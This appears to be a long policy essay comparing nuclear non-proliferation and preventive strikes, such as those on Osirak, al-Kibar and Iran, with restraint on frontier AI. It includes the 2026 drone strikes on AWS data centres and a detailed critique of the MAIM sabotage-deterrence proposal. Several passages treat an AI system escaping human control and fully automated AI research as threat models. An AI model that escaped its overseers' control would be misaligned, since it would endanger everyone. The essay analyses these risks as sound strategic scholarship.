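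South Africa no longer had much use for its nuclear bombs when it gave them up. The National Interest's *Why South Africa Built Nuclear Weapons and Gave Up Nuclear Weapons* points to easing tensions in the region, and suggests that white officials may also not have wanted to leave the bombs to a government led by the African National Congress. De Klerk denied that this was a reason. South Africa kept its nuclear power station near Cape Town and a research reactor that makes isotopes for medical scans.

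Ukraine inherited about 1,900 long-range warheads when the Soviet Union broke up, more than Britain, France and China had combined. Moscow still controlled the launch codes, so the warheads were only a potential deterrent. Ukraine sent them to Russia by 1996 and in return received reactor fuel, debt relief and American money for dismantling missiles. In the Budapest Memorandum of 1994, Russia, the United States and Britain also promised to respect Ukraine's borders, but none of them promised to fight for it.

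Russia broke its promise in 2014 by seizing Crimea, and again in 2022 by invading the rest of the country. The political scientist John Mearsheimer had argued in *The Case for a Ukrainian Nuclear Deterrent* (1993) that Ukraine would need the bomb to keep Russia out. Bill Clinton, who had pressed Ukraine to disarm, said in 2023 that he felt terrible about it. If Ukraine had tried to take control of the warheads, it would have faced pressure from Moscow and Washington while its economy was collapsing, and Russia might have attacked before Ukraine succeeded. Still, the bargain now looks much worse than it did in 1994. Even the civilian nuclear industry that Ukraine kept became a liability when Russian troops seized its largest nuclear power station.

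Some people in countries without nuclear weapons now want them. The Diplomat's *South Korea’s First Attempt at Going Nuclear* (2023) reports a survey in which nearly 77 per cent of South Koreans thought their country needed its own nuclear weapons programme. In Sweden, which has since joined NATO, the columnist Johan Wennstrom has called for reviving the 1960s nuclear weapons programme. In *The End of Inhibition?*, Bell (2023) thinks that American efforts to keep other countries non-nuclear are becoming less effective, partly because of political polarisation in the United States.

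### Why they accepted the price

A protector's guarantee cannot explain all these decisions. Solingen (1994), in *The Political Economy of Nuclear Restraint*, points out that guarantees played no role when Egypt, Argentina, Brazil and South Africa changed course, and that superpower commitments did not stop North Korea, Iraq, Pakistan or Israel from pursuing weapons. She looks at who governs and how they hope to stay in power. A weapons programme is a big risk for leaders who rely on exports, foreign investment and imported technology, because suppliers and lenders may cut them off. Leaders who rely on protected industries and nationalism have less to lose, and may gain from defying outsiders.

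This helps explain why American pressure worked in South Korea. Solingen argues in *Author's Response*, a reply to reviewers of the book *Nuclear Logics*, that Park had staked political stability on economic growth, and that a bomb would have put access to markets, capital and technology at risk. The alliance still mattered, because it protected South Korea while its economy grew. India is a harder case for the theory, since it began opening its economy in 1991 and tested nuclear weapons in 1998. Solingen could answer that a nationalist party had just taken office, but that party continued the economic reforms.

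Paul, in *Power versus Prudence*, gives more weight to regional conflict. States that are not great powers tend to forgo the bomb in regions with little or moderate conflict, and to seek it when they have a long-running rivalry. Paul also considers how far a state's security depends on its allies and adversaries. Sweden fits this account well. By 1961 its prime minister, Tage Erlander, had concluded that a bomb would make the country more vulnerable. South Korea had a bitter rival but depended heavily on the United States, so the first consideration favours seeking the bomb and the second favours forgoing it.

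Both theories are about countries below the top rank, and Solingen explicitly excludes the first five nuclear powers, so they are a better guide to what Sweden or South Korea might do about AI than to what the United States or China would do. A mid-ranking country could forgo building frontier AI and rent it from a leading country, much as Sweden bought enriched uranium. The leading country could then attach conditions, but they would be weaker if the customer had other suppliers. American officials had this worry about South Korea in the 1970s, when other sources of nuclear supplies reduced American leverage, according to a document published by the National Security Archive.

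### What restraint on AI would cost

For a leading state, holding back on AI would mean giving up income as well as arms. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that AI agents could do the work of skilled employees, which would make a country's stock of AI chips a measure of its economic power. The same systems could speed up every kind of military research. The paper compares a country with sole possession of superintelligence to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs.

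Verdier's condition for joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty needs one more term to cover this. The inducements, a + d, had to be at least z − c, the advantage of being armed when a rival was not minus the cost of a bomb. If b is the civilian income that the state would lose by holding back, the condition becomes

a + d ≥ z − c + b

In the earlier example, a state in a bitter rivalry needed an inducement of 7. If b is 10, it needs 17. If companies would pay for the systems anyway, the government saves nothing by abstaining, so c falls from 3 to 0 and the inducement it needs rises to 20.

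Companies are spending as if b were large. Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) reports that the chipmaker Nvidia had revenue of $115.8 billion in one quarter, about 93 per cent of it from data centres. At that rate, a year's revenue would exceed 1 per cent of American GDP. Hendrycks and colleagues put the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, at 0.4 per cent. According to census figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026), a quarter of American businesses use AI, as do more than 60 per cent of computing and publishing firms.

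The measured benefits of AI are much smaller so far. The economist Jason Furman estimates in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026) that building data centres has raised American output by only about 0.3 per cent, because most of the money goes on imports. He calls the signs of higher productivity "debatable and not large". In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, only 37 per cent of companies reported any effect on operating profit, the same share as before.

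If these figures are right, a country that held back today would lose little of its current output. But governments and investors are betting on future gains, and whether a state will accept a limit depends on the expected value of b. A limit would also cause immediate losses for anyone who had paid for data centres in the hope of much better systems.

Solingen's theory suggests that forgoing frontier AI would also be harder politically than forgoing nuclear weapons. Exporters, investors and skilled professionals favoured nuclear restraint because a bomb threatened their business, but many of the same people earn their living from AI.

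### Telling one use from another

Restraint also requires each side to check on the other, and a technology's civilian value makes this harder. Vaynman and Volpe's 2023 article *Dual Use Deception* classifies technologies by two variables, distinguishability and integration. Distinguishability is how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian uses. It depends on what the equipment looks like, how a country develops and deploys it, and how fast the country could convert it. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology.

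If outsiders cannot easily tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, they need more intrusive inspections. If the technology is also widely used, those inspections will expose many other secrets. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination a "dead zone" for arms control and expect AI to fall into it.

| Technology | Can outsiders tell the uses apart? | How widely used? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
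| Fission | Hardly | Narrowly | A treaty with intrusive inspections |
| Pathogens, 1915–53 | Hardly | Narrowly | A ban on use in war |
| Pathogens since 1953 | Hardly | Widely by industry, narrowly by armed forces | A ban with no inspectors |
| AI | Hardly | Widely by both | No effective limits expected |

Nuclear technology is hard to inspect. The same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb, and an American official said in 1967 that outsiders could often find a nuclear facility but could rarely tell what went on inside. But countries could tolerate inspectors, who learn little about tanks or aircraft from visiting a nuclear plant. West Germany worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets, but only those of its nuclear industry. By contrast, Vaynman and Volpe expect that telling a military AI system from a civilian one would require access to its inner workings,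 which might give away secrets about many other weapons and products.

The theory fits the record well, but its forecast for AI is less certain than it looks. Chemical weapons get the same scores as modern pathogens, yet the Chemical Weapons Convention has inspectors, so the two variables alone don't determine the outcome. Vaynman and Volpe also tested the theory only on weapons and the vehicles that carry them, leaving out technologies such as electricity and microprocessors that merely improve other things. AI arguably belongs with those. No treaty limits microprocessors, but states never had much reason to want one.

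Technologies can become easier or harder to limit over time. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union launched spacecraft and nuclear missiles with the same boosters from the same sites. By the early 1970s the missiles were in silos and the space rockets had grown larger, so Americans could tell them apart, and limits on missiles became easier to agree on. But by the 1980s so many satellites could serve as weapons that the superpowers could not agree on a ban.

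For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states limit what others do with a technology instead of what they possess. Like a taboo on use, such a limit allows a response only after the harm is done. That may be tolerable for a cyberattack on a power grid, but it would be too late for an AI system that had already escaped human control.

### Limiting only the frontier

States might give up much less if they limited only frontier AI. They could cap the largest training runs, which use huge numbers of chips to create new models. Or they could forbid intelligence recursion, meaning AI research done entirely by AI systems, with each generation designing the next. Banks and hospitals would keep the models they already have. South Korea accepted a similar limit when it kept its reactors but gave up its plan to buy a reprocessing plant from France.

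A limit on frontier AI would reduce output little at first. Three-quarters of American businesses do not use AI yet, so existing models could keep raising output for years as more firms adopt them. But if each year of progress at the frontier would have added 0.5 per cent to output, then output would be 0.5 per cent lower than without the limit in the first year and 2.5 per cent lower in the fifth. Governments that agreed to the limit might therefore find it harder to keep as the loss grew.

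It would also be hard to keep a limit on AI training in the right place. Better methods let developers get the same ability from smaller training runs, so a fixed cap would gradually stop working, and a cap lowered to compensate would eventually cover ordinary commercial models. Recursion is even harder to separate from normal business, because an AI system that can write a bank's software can also write the software for training its successor. Large data centres are easy to find, but as with the nuclear plants of 1967, outsiders may not be able to tell what goes on inside.

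Limiting only frontier AI answers most of the economic objection for the first few years, but less of it later. It does little to answer the military objection, because the frontier is where a state would expect to gain a decisive lead over its rivals. The military loss would therefore be about as large as under a broader limit, and a leading state would have no protector to make up for it.

### If the winner might lose control

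Racing for that lead makes less sense if the winner cannot control what it builds. Hendrycks and colleagues stress that if one state loses control of its AI, every other state is in danger. By contrast, a country could build the bomb without much risk of destroying itself in the process.

A simple example shows how much this could change. Suppose a lead in AI is worth 10 to the state that has it and -10 to its rival, while losing control of AI is worth -1,000 to each and makes any lead worthless. The chance of losing control is 20 per cent if one state races and 20.5 per cent if both do. The table gives the expected result for the state whose choices are listed in the rows.

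| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0 | −208 |
| Race | −192 | −205 |

If the rival holds back, racing is a very bad choice, even though it would probably bring a lead. An agreement could therefore largely enforce itself as long as each side trusted the other to keep it. But if the rival is already racing, most of the danger already exists, so joining in is slightly better. Holding back would be best in both cases only if the second racer added more than 0.8 percentage points to the risk, which is quite possible because competition might make both sides careless.

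On these figures, the danger narrows the gap between AI and the bomb more than a limit on the frontier does, because it makes the prize not worth having. But the danger deters only leaders who believe in it. A government that put the risk from its own project below about 1 per cent would still choose to race alone. This threshold is the same as in Schelling's example because the gain and the loss are the same. The two sides may judge the risk differently, and the more optimistic one would be more likely to race.

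Leaders deciding about nuclear weapons could see from the ruins of Hiroshima what they were risking, but no comparable disaster has shown what losing control of a superintelligence would be like. If leaders wait for one, they will be too late to prevent it. Erlander, who had studied physics at university and took advice from leading scientists, still needed about a decade to turn against a Swedish bomb. A leader deciding about AI might have only a year or two.

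## Attacks on nuclear programmes and on data centres

A government that does not trust a rival to hold back can try a preventive attack, which is a strike or act of sabotage meant to keep the rival from gaining a future capability. Unlike retaliation, it comes before the rival has done any harm, so the attacker has to guess what the rival is building and what it would do with it. The proposal to deter a race to superintelligence by threatening sabotage would work only if governments were willing to act on such guesses. Several governments had to decide whether to attack when a rival was getting close to the bomb.

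### The American plans against China

President Kennedy thought a Chinese nuclear test might be the worst event of the 1960s. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2001) uses declassified records to show that his officials did more than talk about stopping it. In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff listed options that ran from propaganda and sabotage to a blockade, conventional bombing and a tactical nuclear strike. In their covering memo, they called open military force "unrealistic" and warned that China might retaliate if the United States acted alone.

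Kennedy therefore wanted Soviet help. In July he told his envoy in Moscow to find out whether Khrushchev would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action. Khrushchev was not interested. He said a nuclear-armed China would be more restrained, since those without the weapons shouted the loudest. That September Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's ruler, proposed a commando raid. Kennedy doubted that 300 to 500 men could fly as far as the plant at Baotou without being shot down.

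Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, then made the first careful study of whether an attack would be worthwhile. He argued that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power in Asia, because the United States could devastate China and China could not do the same in return. He thought an attack would only "buy some time", perhaps four or five years, and China would probably rebuild underground. China might also retaliate against Taiwan or American bases, and the United States might not know where all the important plants were.

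He was right to worry about the targets. American analysts assumed that China's first bomb would use plutonium and mistook the Baotou plant for the reactor that would make it. The bomb instead used enriched uranium from a plant at Lanzhou, which Johnson thought China might never finish. Lanzhou had produced its first satisfactory bomb material by January 1964. A raid on Baotou could have started a war without preventing the test.

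On 15 September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson accepted his advisers' view that it would be better to let China test than to take "unprovoked unilateral U.S. military action". China tested a month later. Johnson wanted to avoid war with China, Moscow had refused to help, and he was seven weeks from an election in which he was running as the candidate of peace. Burr and Richelson cannot say how much the election mattered. They conclude that officials who expected a nuclear China to stay cautious were much closer to the truth than Kennedy had been.

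### Reactors in Iraq and Syria

In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-supplied research reactor near Baghdad that was under international inspection. Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, said that Saddam Hussein would otherwise have produced "three, four, five bombs", as quoted by the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian.

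The raid hit its target, but it may have made Iraq more determined to get the bomb. Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak*, which draws on new Iraqi sources, finds that the raid triggered a secret weapons programme where none had existed. Iraq had to take a slower, harder technical route and wasted much effort, but ten years later it was on the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability. The Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux* reports that Saddam committed to a tenfold increase in scientists and money.

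Defenders of the raid can point out that Iraq's slower route gave Israel time. The raid also made France unwilling to help Iraq any further, according to *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2012). Without the raid, Saddam might still have started a weapons programme, and with a working reactor he might have finished it sooner. But the Gulf War and the inspections that followed stopped him, not the raid, and they happened because he invaded Kuwait, which Israel could not have foreseen in 1981.

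Israel's attack on Syria in September 2007 is a better case for prevention. Syria was building a reactor at al-Kibar with North Korean help and had not yet started it up. President George W. Bush had turned down an Israeli request to bomb it, expecting "severe blowback" from an unannounced attack on a sovereign country. Israel then bombed it itself, and few governments protested. Syria bulldozed the ruins and is not known to have tried again. The conditions were unusually good, since Syria had put its main facility in one place and depended on foreign help. It also had a reason to stay quiet, because it wanted to hide what it had been building.

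### Sabotage and bombing in Iran

Iran's programme was much larger, and its enemies first attacked it in secret. Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges used to enrich uranium at the Natanz plant. Press reports attribute the worm to the United States and Israel, though neither has admitted responsibility. The Institute for Science and International Security estimated that it may have disabled about 1,000 centrifuges. Iran replaced them within months, and estimates of the delay to its programme range from almost nothing to about two years. The sabotage neither started a war nor persuaded Iran to stop enriching uranium.

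In June 2025 Israel and the United States openly bombed Iran for twelve days. According to Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the bombing destroyed or badly damaged every known enrichment plant except one at Isfahan, which Iran had declared but never let inspectors visit. Iranian officials said enrichment had stopped because of the damage. But Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, not far below weapons grade, probably survived, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*.

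The IAEA put that stock at 440.9 kilograms on the day the attacks began, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). By the agency's measure, about 42 kilograms is enough for one bomb if a country enriches it further, so Iran had enough for ten.

The United States and Israel attacked again in 2026, in a much wider war. By that November Iran had still not let inspectors return to the sites bombed in 2025. The Jerusalem Post's *UN nuclear watchdog raises alarm over uninspected Iran uranium enrichment plant* reports that the IAEA did not know the exact location of the enrichment plant at Isfahan or whether it held nuclear material. The attacks set back Iran's ability to enrich uranium, but outsiders lost track of the uranium it already had. It is too early to say that Iran will follow Iraq. There is no public proof that it has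 begun to build a bomb, but if it does, other countries will now find it harder to notice.

### When states attack, and whom

*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) examines the known cases from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a country without nuclear weapons. States were more likely to do so if they had already fought the target country, if it was highly autocratic, or if the two countries' foreign policy interests diverged. Neither the prospect of military retaliation nor concern about international condemnation seemed to deter them.

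The estimated effect of past fighting is 2.845 on the model's scale, with a standard error of 1.006. An effect that large would be unlikely to arise by chance, but the estimate is imprecise, with a 95 per cent range from about 0.9 to 4.8. Fox and colleagues obtained the same figures in 2020 when they reran Fuhrmann and Kreps's analysis, which makes a calculation error unlikely but adds no new cases.

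The finding about retaliation is harder to accept, since fear of a wider war helped to stop the American plans against China. The mismatch may arise partly because the data include plans as well as attacks. If a government considers an attack and then drops the plan out of fear, the case still counts as one in which the danger did not deter it. Fuhrmann lists several such cases. Indira Gandhi approved a strike on Pakistan's enrichment plant in the 1980s, then called it off at the last minute. In 1994 American officials were "prepared to risk a war" to stop North Korea's programme, but made a deal with the country instead. Pakistan and North Korea both later tested nuclear weapons.

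In 2012 Fuhrmann and Kreps counted only two peacetime strikes on nuclear programmes since 1941, the Israeli raids on Iraq and Syria. They thought an attack on Iran was less likely than press coverage implied, partly because Israel and Iran had never fought a direct war. That had changed by 2025, as the two countries exchanged strikes twice in 2024. They also doubted that an attack would work, because Iran had spread out its facilities and might have hidden some. The uninspected plant at Isfahan suggests that this concern was justified.

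Almost all the states that suffered such attacks were weaker than the attacker and had no nuclear weapons. There are a few partial exceptions:

- **China, 1969.** During that year's border fighting, the Soviet Union threatened China's nuclear facilities. It did not attack, and Burr and Richelson leave open whether it really meant to.
- **Israel, 1991.** Iraq fired missiles at Israel's main nuclear site, Dimona, during the Gulf War and missed. Israel already had nuclear weapons, but Iraq was already under heavy American bombing.
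- **North Korea, around 2010.** Reuters reported in 2015 that the United States had tried to use a version of Stuxnet against North Korea, which already had the bomb, and had failed to get it in.

Nuclear weapons may not be the whole reason for this pattern. China had no bomb in 1964 and still escaped attack, probably because it was so large and a war with it would have been so dangerous. Rivals also have less to prevent once a state has the bomb. But the superpowers went on developing weapons that the other side feared, including hydrogen bombs, long-range missiles and missiles with several warheads, and neither bombed the other's laboratories or factories to stop this. That is the closest nuclear parallel to an AI race between the United States and China, and it suggests that open preventive attacks between nuclear powers are unlikely. It is weaker evidence about covert sabotage. The attempt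 against North Korea shows that a government may risk sabotage even when the target has nuclear weapons.

Attacks are also hard to time. Israel hit the Syrian reactor before it was running, when one raid could still end the project. But an early attack is the hardest to justify, because the evidence of danger is weakest then. By the time the evidence is good, the target may have several plants, a stockpile and people who know how to rebuild.

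### The drone strikes on Amazon's data centres

Before sunrise on 1 March 2026, during Iran's war with the United States and Israel, Iranian drones struck two data centres in the United Arab Emirates belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from the London defence institute RUSI, adds that debris from a nearby strike damaged a third data centre, in Bahrain. Kahn (2026), in the Fortune article *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, says drones or missiles struck all three.

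The attacks forced the sites offline and interrupted banking, payments, delivery apps and business software across the region. AWS advised customers to move their work to data centres outside the conflict area.

Iran's Fars News Agency said the Bahrain attack was deliberate and was meant "to identify the role of these centers" in supporting enemy military and intelligence work. The American military runs some of its work on AWS, including some uses of Anthropic's AI model Claude. AWS would not comment on the Iranian statement, and it is not publicly known whether the strikes affected any military work. If RUSI is right about the debris, Fars may have been claiming credit for an accident. RUSI thinks Iran very probably did aim at the Emirati sites, but is highly unlikely to have known whether American or Israeli forces used them. It suggests Iran also wanted to frighten off investors and disrupt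 daily life.

Iranian media then published lists of further targets linked to American companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. Axios' *Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era* reports that the head of the power company Constellation asked who will insure a $20 billion facility that a $5,000 drone can take out. But the Gulf states did not give up their AI plans. *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans* (Soliman, 2026) reports that the investment company Brookfield confirmed a $20 billion data centre partnership with Qatar, while some American technology companies preferred to wait and see.

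The strikes show that data centres are vulnerable to attack from the air. Their owners have mostly protected them only against intruders. Good air defence reduces the danger but does not remove it. By Soliman's figures, 253 of the 5,208 drones that Iran launched up to 6 May hit something. Stopping about 95 per cent of drones may be enough to protect a city, but not a single building worth billions.

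It is much less clear that such strikes could halt a frontier AI project, because Iran was not trying to halt one. The sites it hit served ordinary cloud customers, many of whom could move their work elsewhere. A large training run would be harder to move because it needs a great many chips in one place. But after a strike, the developers might still have copies of the model and would certainly still have their knowledge, as Iraq's scientists did after losing their reactor.

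Iran was also already under American and Israeli attack, so it had less reason to fear starting a war. Its decision is therefore weak evidence of what a government at peace would do to a nuclear-armed rival. The location of the sites may matter more. America's nuclear arsenal did not protect an American company's buildings in the Gulf, and developers are planning a campus in Abu Dhabi that would be the largest AI facility outside the United States. A rival that wanted to slow American AI might see a site like that as less dangerous to attack than one on American territory.

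## The proposal to deter superintelligence by threatening sabotage

Iran attacked data centres during a war. Hendrycks and colleagues predict that a great power would attack a rival's data centres even in peacetime to stop it from building superintelligence, and that a state which expects this will not try to build superintelligence alone. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD). It requires no world state and, in its simplest form, no treaty. If it works, rival governments could restrain AI much as they have avoided nuclear war.

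### Why a rival would step in

The argument is that a country behind in developing superintelligence has a reason to stop the leading country's project without knowing how it will turn out, because both possible outcomes threaten its survival. If the leading country loses control of its superintelligence, everyone is in danger. If it keeps control, it may gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its rivals can no longer resist.

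Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish an advantage that would defeat nuclear deterrence from a smaller one. A cyberweapon that could suddenly wreck a country's infrastructure would let its owner bully other states, but those states would still have nuclear weapons as protection. A way to find every submarine, or a missile defence that stopped every missile, would remove that protection.

The fear that a rival will gain a decisive strategic advantage is a stronger motive for attack than the United States had against China in the 1960s. Robert Johnson argued then that the balance of power would stay much the same, but an adviser who expected a rival to gain such an advantage could not make that argument.

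Critics doubt that one country could get so far ahead. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney note that from 2022 to 2025 AI advanced at a manageable pace and China stayed only about six months behind. They add that China could probably steal the leading models, and that nuclear states could protect their forces against attacks that use AI.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that an intelligence recursion could turn a small lead into a huge one. If automation made research ten times as fast, a country that started six months early would make what used to be five years of progress before its rival could begin. This answers the point about a six-month gap, but not the one about theft. A rival that stole the model partway through would catch up at once, though it might fall behind again if it had fewer chips.

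### From spying to missile strikes

Under MAIM, a worried state would respond in steps. It would start with spying, then move to covert sabotage, which might look like an ordinary technical failure. It would then turn to open cyberattacks, physical strikes on data centres or power plants, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical strikes would probably be unnecessary.

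They also argue that MAIM is already the default because AI projects are so exposed to sabotage. The largest data centres are above ground, and nothing can yet defend them against hypersonic missiles. Burying one could take three to five times as long as building a normal one and push the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and it would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff.

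Vulnerability to sabotage deters a state from racing to superintelligence only if that state expects an attack. David Abecassis asks in *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, why nobody has yet observed threats or sabotage aimed at stopping AI progress, apart from export controls. Perhaps no project has looked dangerous enough so far, or the sabotage was secret, but neither explanation is evidence that states already deter each other.

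Hendrycks and colleagues accept that the standoff would need upkeep. They cite the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the superpowers agreed to leave their cities exposed, and want a similar understanding that nobody will fortify data centres. They say governments should build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and keep advanced chips away from reckless regimes. Governments should also tell each other what each step of sabotage would mean, so that nobody mistakes a cyberattack for the start of a war.

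States would also need to distinguish a data centre used in a bid for dominance from one that runs chatbots. Hendrycks and colleagues hope the threat of sabotage would push rivals into accepting inspections. AI systems might eventually carry out these inspections and report only whether a site was following the rules. That would ease the conflict between verification and security that Coe and Vaynman describe. But Hendrycks and colleagues call such inspectors speculative, and both sides would have to trust the software.

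Some of this upkeep conflicts with another part of the plan, because *Superintelligence Strategy* also asks companies to guard their models against theft by terrorists. Better security makes it harder for a rival government to look inside the companies and judge whether it is in danger. Delaney notes in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* that someone who favours MAIM might therefore want the United States to stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity.

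### How it differs from nuclear deterrence

Hendrycks and Khoja say that they compare MAIM with MAD mainly to help explain it. The nuclear threat is to retaliate, whereas MAIM works by pre-emption, and they liken it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. (In the usual terms of strategy, sabotaging an unfinished project is a preventive attack.)

| | Nuclear deterrence (MAD) | Threatened sabotage (MAIM) |
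|---|---|---|
| What triggers the response | A nuclear attack | A project that looks like a bid for dominance |
| When the response comes | After the attack | Before the project succeeds |
| What the response achieves | Punishment | Delay or failure of the project |
| What has to stay exposed | Cities | Data centres |
| What leaders most need to know | Who attacked | What a rival is building |
| What happens if they wait | They can still retaliate | They may be too late |
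| How long it should last | Indefinitely | Some years, until states can verify limits |

In one respect, the threat of sabotage is more believable than the threat of nuclear retaliation, because sabotage could stop what the saboteur fears.

The same feature makes MAIM less stable. A government with a second-strike capability can wait, but one that fears a rival's AI project loses its chance to stop the project if it waits too long. Its position is closer to Bostrom's "safe first strike" than to the standoff of the later Cold War, because it gains by acting early.

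Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that make MAD work. They judge that MAIM lacks four of them: a clear red line, good visibility, reliable attribution and a shared understanding of the rules. They are unsure about the other three: whether the ability to retaliate would survive an attack, whether retaliation would succeed, and whether states could keep control of the technology. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this holds MAIM to the standards of a different kind of deterrence, and that MAD survived even though reality often strained its assumptions. Their reply is fair about retaliation, but a state that plans to act before the danger arrives needs even better information than one that can wait for an attack.

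### Seeing the danger in time

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that states will often not know how close a rival is to superintelligence. They can count chips and data centres, but progress also depends on new algorithms, which satellites cannot detect. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with a model that had cost much less to develop than its American rivals. Arnold also expects progress to come in bursts, and at least a dozen American laboratories were developing frontier models when he wrote. Finally, spying to check a rival's progress looks much like spying to steal its methods.

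A state could mistakenly ignore a real bid for dominance or attack a harmless project, such as a national cloud computing service. The second mistake could be common even with good intelligence. Suppose 20 out of 1,000 large AI projects are real bids for dominance, and analysts recognise 90 per cent of them but also wrongly flag 10 per cent of the harmless projects. They would flag 18 real bids and 98 harmless projects, so about five in six of their warnings would be false.

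Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility is dangerous, but say it would be just as dangerous in a race without MAIM. They are right that fear and bad intelligence would exist anyway, but a government that has promised to act on its suspicions is under more pressure to act on a false one.

Hendrycks and Khoja expect inspections to improve matters over time. Abecassis finds the original version of this idea circular, because a state must be able to see a violation before it can threaten to punish one, yet it is supposed to gain that ability by making the threat. It could avoid this problem by threatening something other than AI projects, but its rival would see that as blackmail. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that states can start with ordinary espionage and move on to inspections later. That is possible, but the standoff would then be most prone to error at the beginning.

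### Where to draw the line

Hendrycks and colleagues most want to hold the line at intelligence recursion, or fully automated AI research. Abecassis thinks this is about as late as anyone could respond. A company that uses AI to write ordinary software could very quickly switch the same systems to AI research, and the result might be a decisive weapon. Recursion may also not begin at a single moment, because AI already speeds up researchers and will do so more with each model. A racing state could advance in small steps, none of them large enough to justify an attack.

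Moving the line back to the training of dangerous models would not fully solve this. Developers cannot reliably predict what a new model will be able to do, and they can improve it a good deal after training. Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. Outsiders can monitor those more easily, but this line would delay some of the benefits of AI.

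Hendrycks and Khoja reply that, in most projections, a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to act. They also argue that deterrence does not need a precise threshold. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. Delaney gives the example of Russian aircraft near NATO countries. Russia does not know exactly which incursion would get a plane shot down, but it would probably be bolder if it knew that none would.

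These examples are less helpful than they look. A country can easily avoid attacking a power grid or flying over a border because neither is part of ordinary business, whereas the leading AI companies are already trying to automate more of their research. If the line is vague, a government that wanted to respect it would have to either guess where it is or stop profitable work well short of any real danger.

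### What a racing state would lose

In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) raise a more basic objection, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. They argue that a state loses its project whether it gives it up or a rival destroys it, so stopping has "essentially the same costs as being the victim of a MAIM attack". If they are right, the state might as well continue despite the threat.

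Suppose that winning the race is worth 100, that not racing is worth 0, and that a state which races has a 20 per cent chance of success before its rivals sabotage the project. If C is what sabotage costs the state beyond what it would have lost by not racing, the expected value of racing is

0.2 × 100 − 0.8 × C

The value of racing is positive unless C is more than 25. If sabotage only destroys the project and C is close to 0, racing is worth about 20 and the threat fails. The value of C needed to deter racing depends heavily on how well sabotage works.

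| Chance that the racing state succeeds | Extra cost needed to deter it |
|---|---|
| 5% | 5.3 |
| 20% | 25 |
| 50% | 100 |
| 80% | 400 |

Sabotage would need to be very reliable to deter a state without the threat of something worse, and Abecassis doubts that it would be. Developers who noticed damage to a training run could go back to an earlier copy, and those who lost some chips could switch off the rest before the attack spread. Even Stuxnet probably hit only 11 per cent of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached. If sabotage merely delays a project, the saboteur has to threaten more, such as attacks on targets unrelated to AI. That would raise C, but the saboteur would then be threatening war rather than just threatening to stop a project.

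The figure of 25 also assumes that a state which stops is no worse off than before. If stopping would let a rival win, and the state values that outcome at −100, then success is worth 200 more than stopping and C has to exceed 50. MAIM can therefore work only if it restrains both sides. If China sabotaged American projects while building its own, the United States would have a strong reason to continue.

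Fear of losing control, by contrast, makes deterrence easier. If completing the project carries a 5 per cent chance of a disaster valued at −1,000, the project's value falls from 100 to 45, and the loss needed to deter it falls from 25 to about 11. Above a risk of roughly 9 per cent, racing would not be worthwhile even without sabotage. The threat therefore matters most for leaders who think their own project is fairly safe.

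Leaders might also race even if they believe the risk is high. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton said he would accept at most a three-in-a-million risk of igniting the atmosphere. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials in an AI race would tolerate a risk above 10 per cent if the alternative was losing to a rival.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply to the objection about costs that MAIM can be useful even if it fails to stop the race. A state that expected sabotage would have to spend money on protection, which would slow its research. If the threat applied mainly to recursion, the state might choose a safer method. If it fortified its data centres and refused to negotiate, its rivals would at least know what it intended. These benefits are real, but they support a weaker claim than the original comparison with nuclear deterrence, because a government that watches a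 rival fortify itself and then considers "sober next steps" is no longer in a stable standoff.

### Whether anyone would carry out the threat

A state that attacked an American data centre would risk retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 American nuclear posture review allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. They suggest that the United States could deter sabotage by promising massive retaliation.

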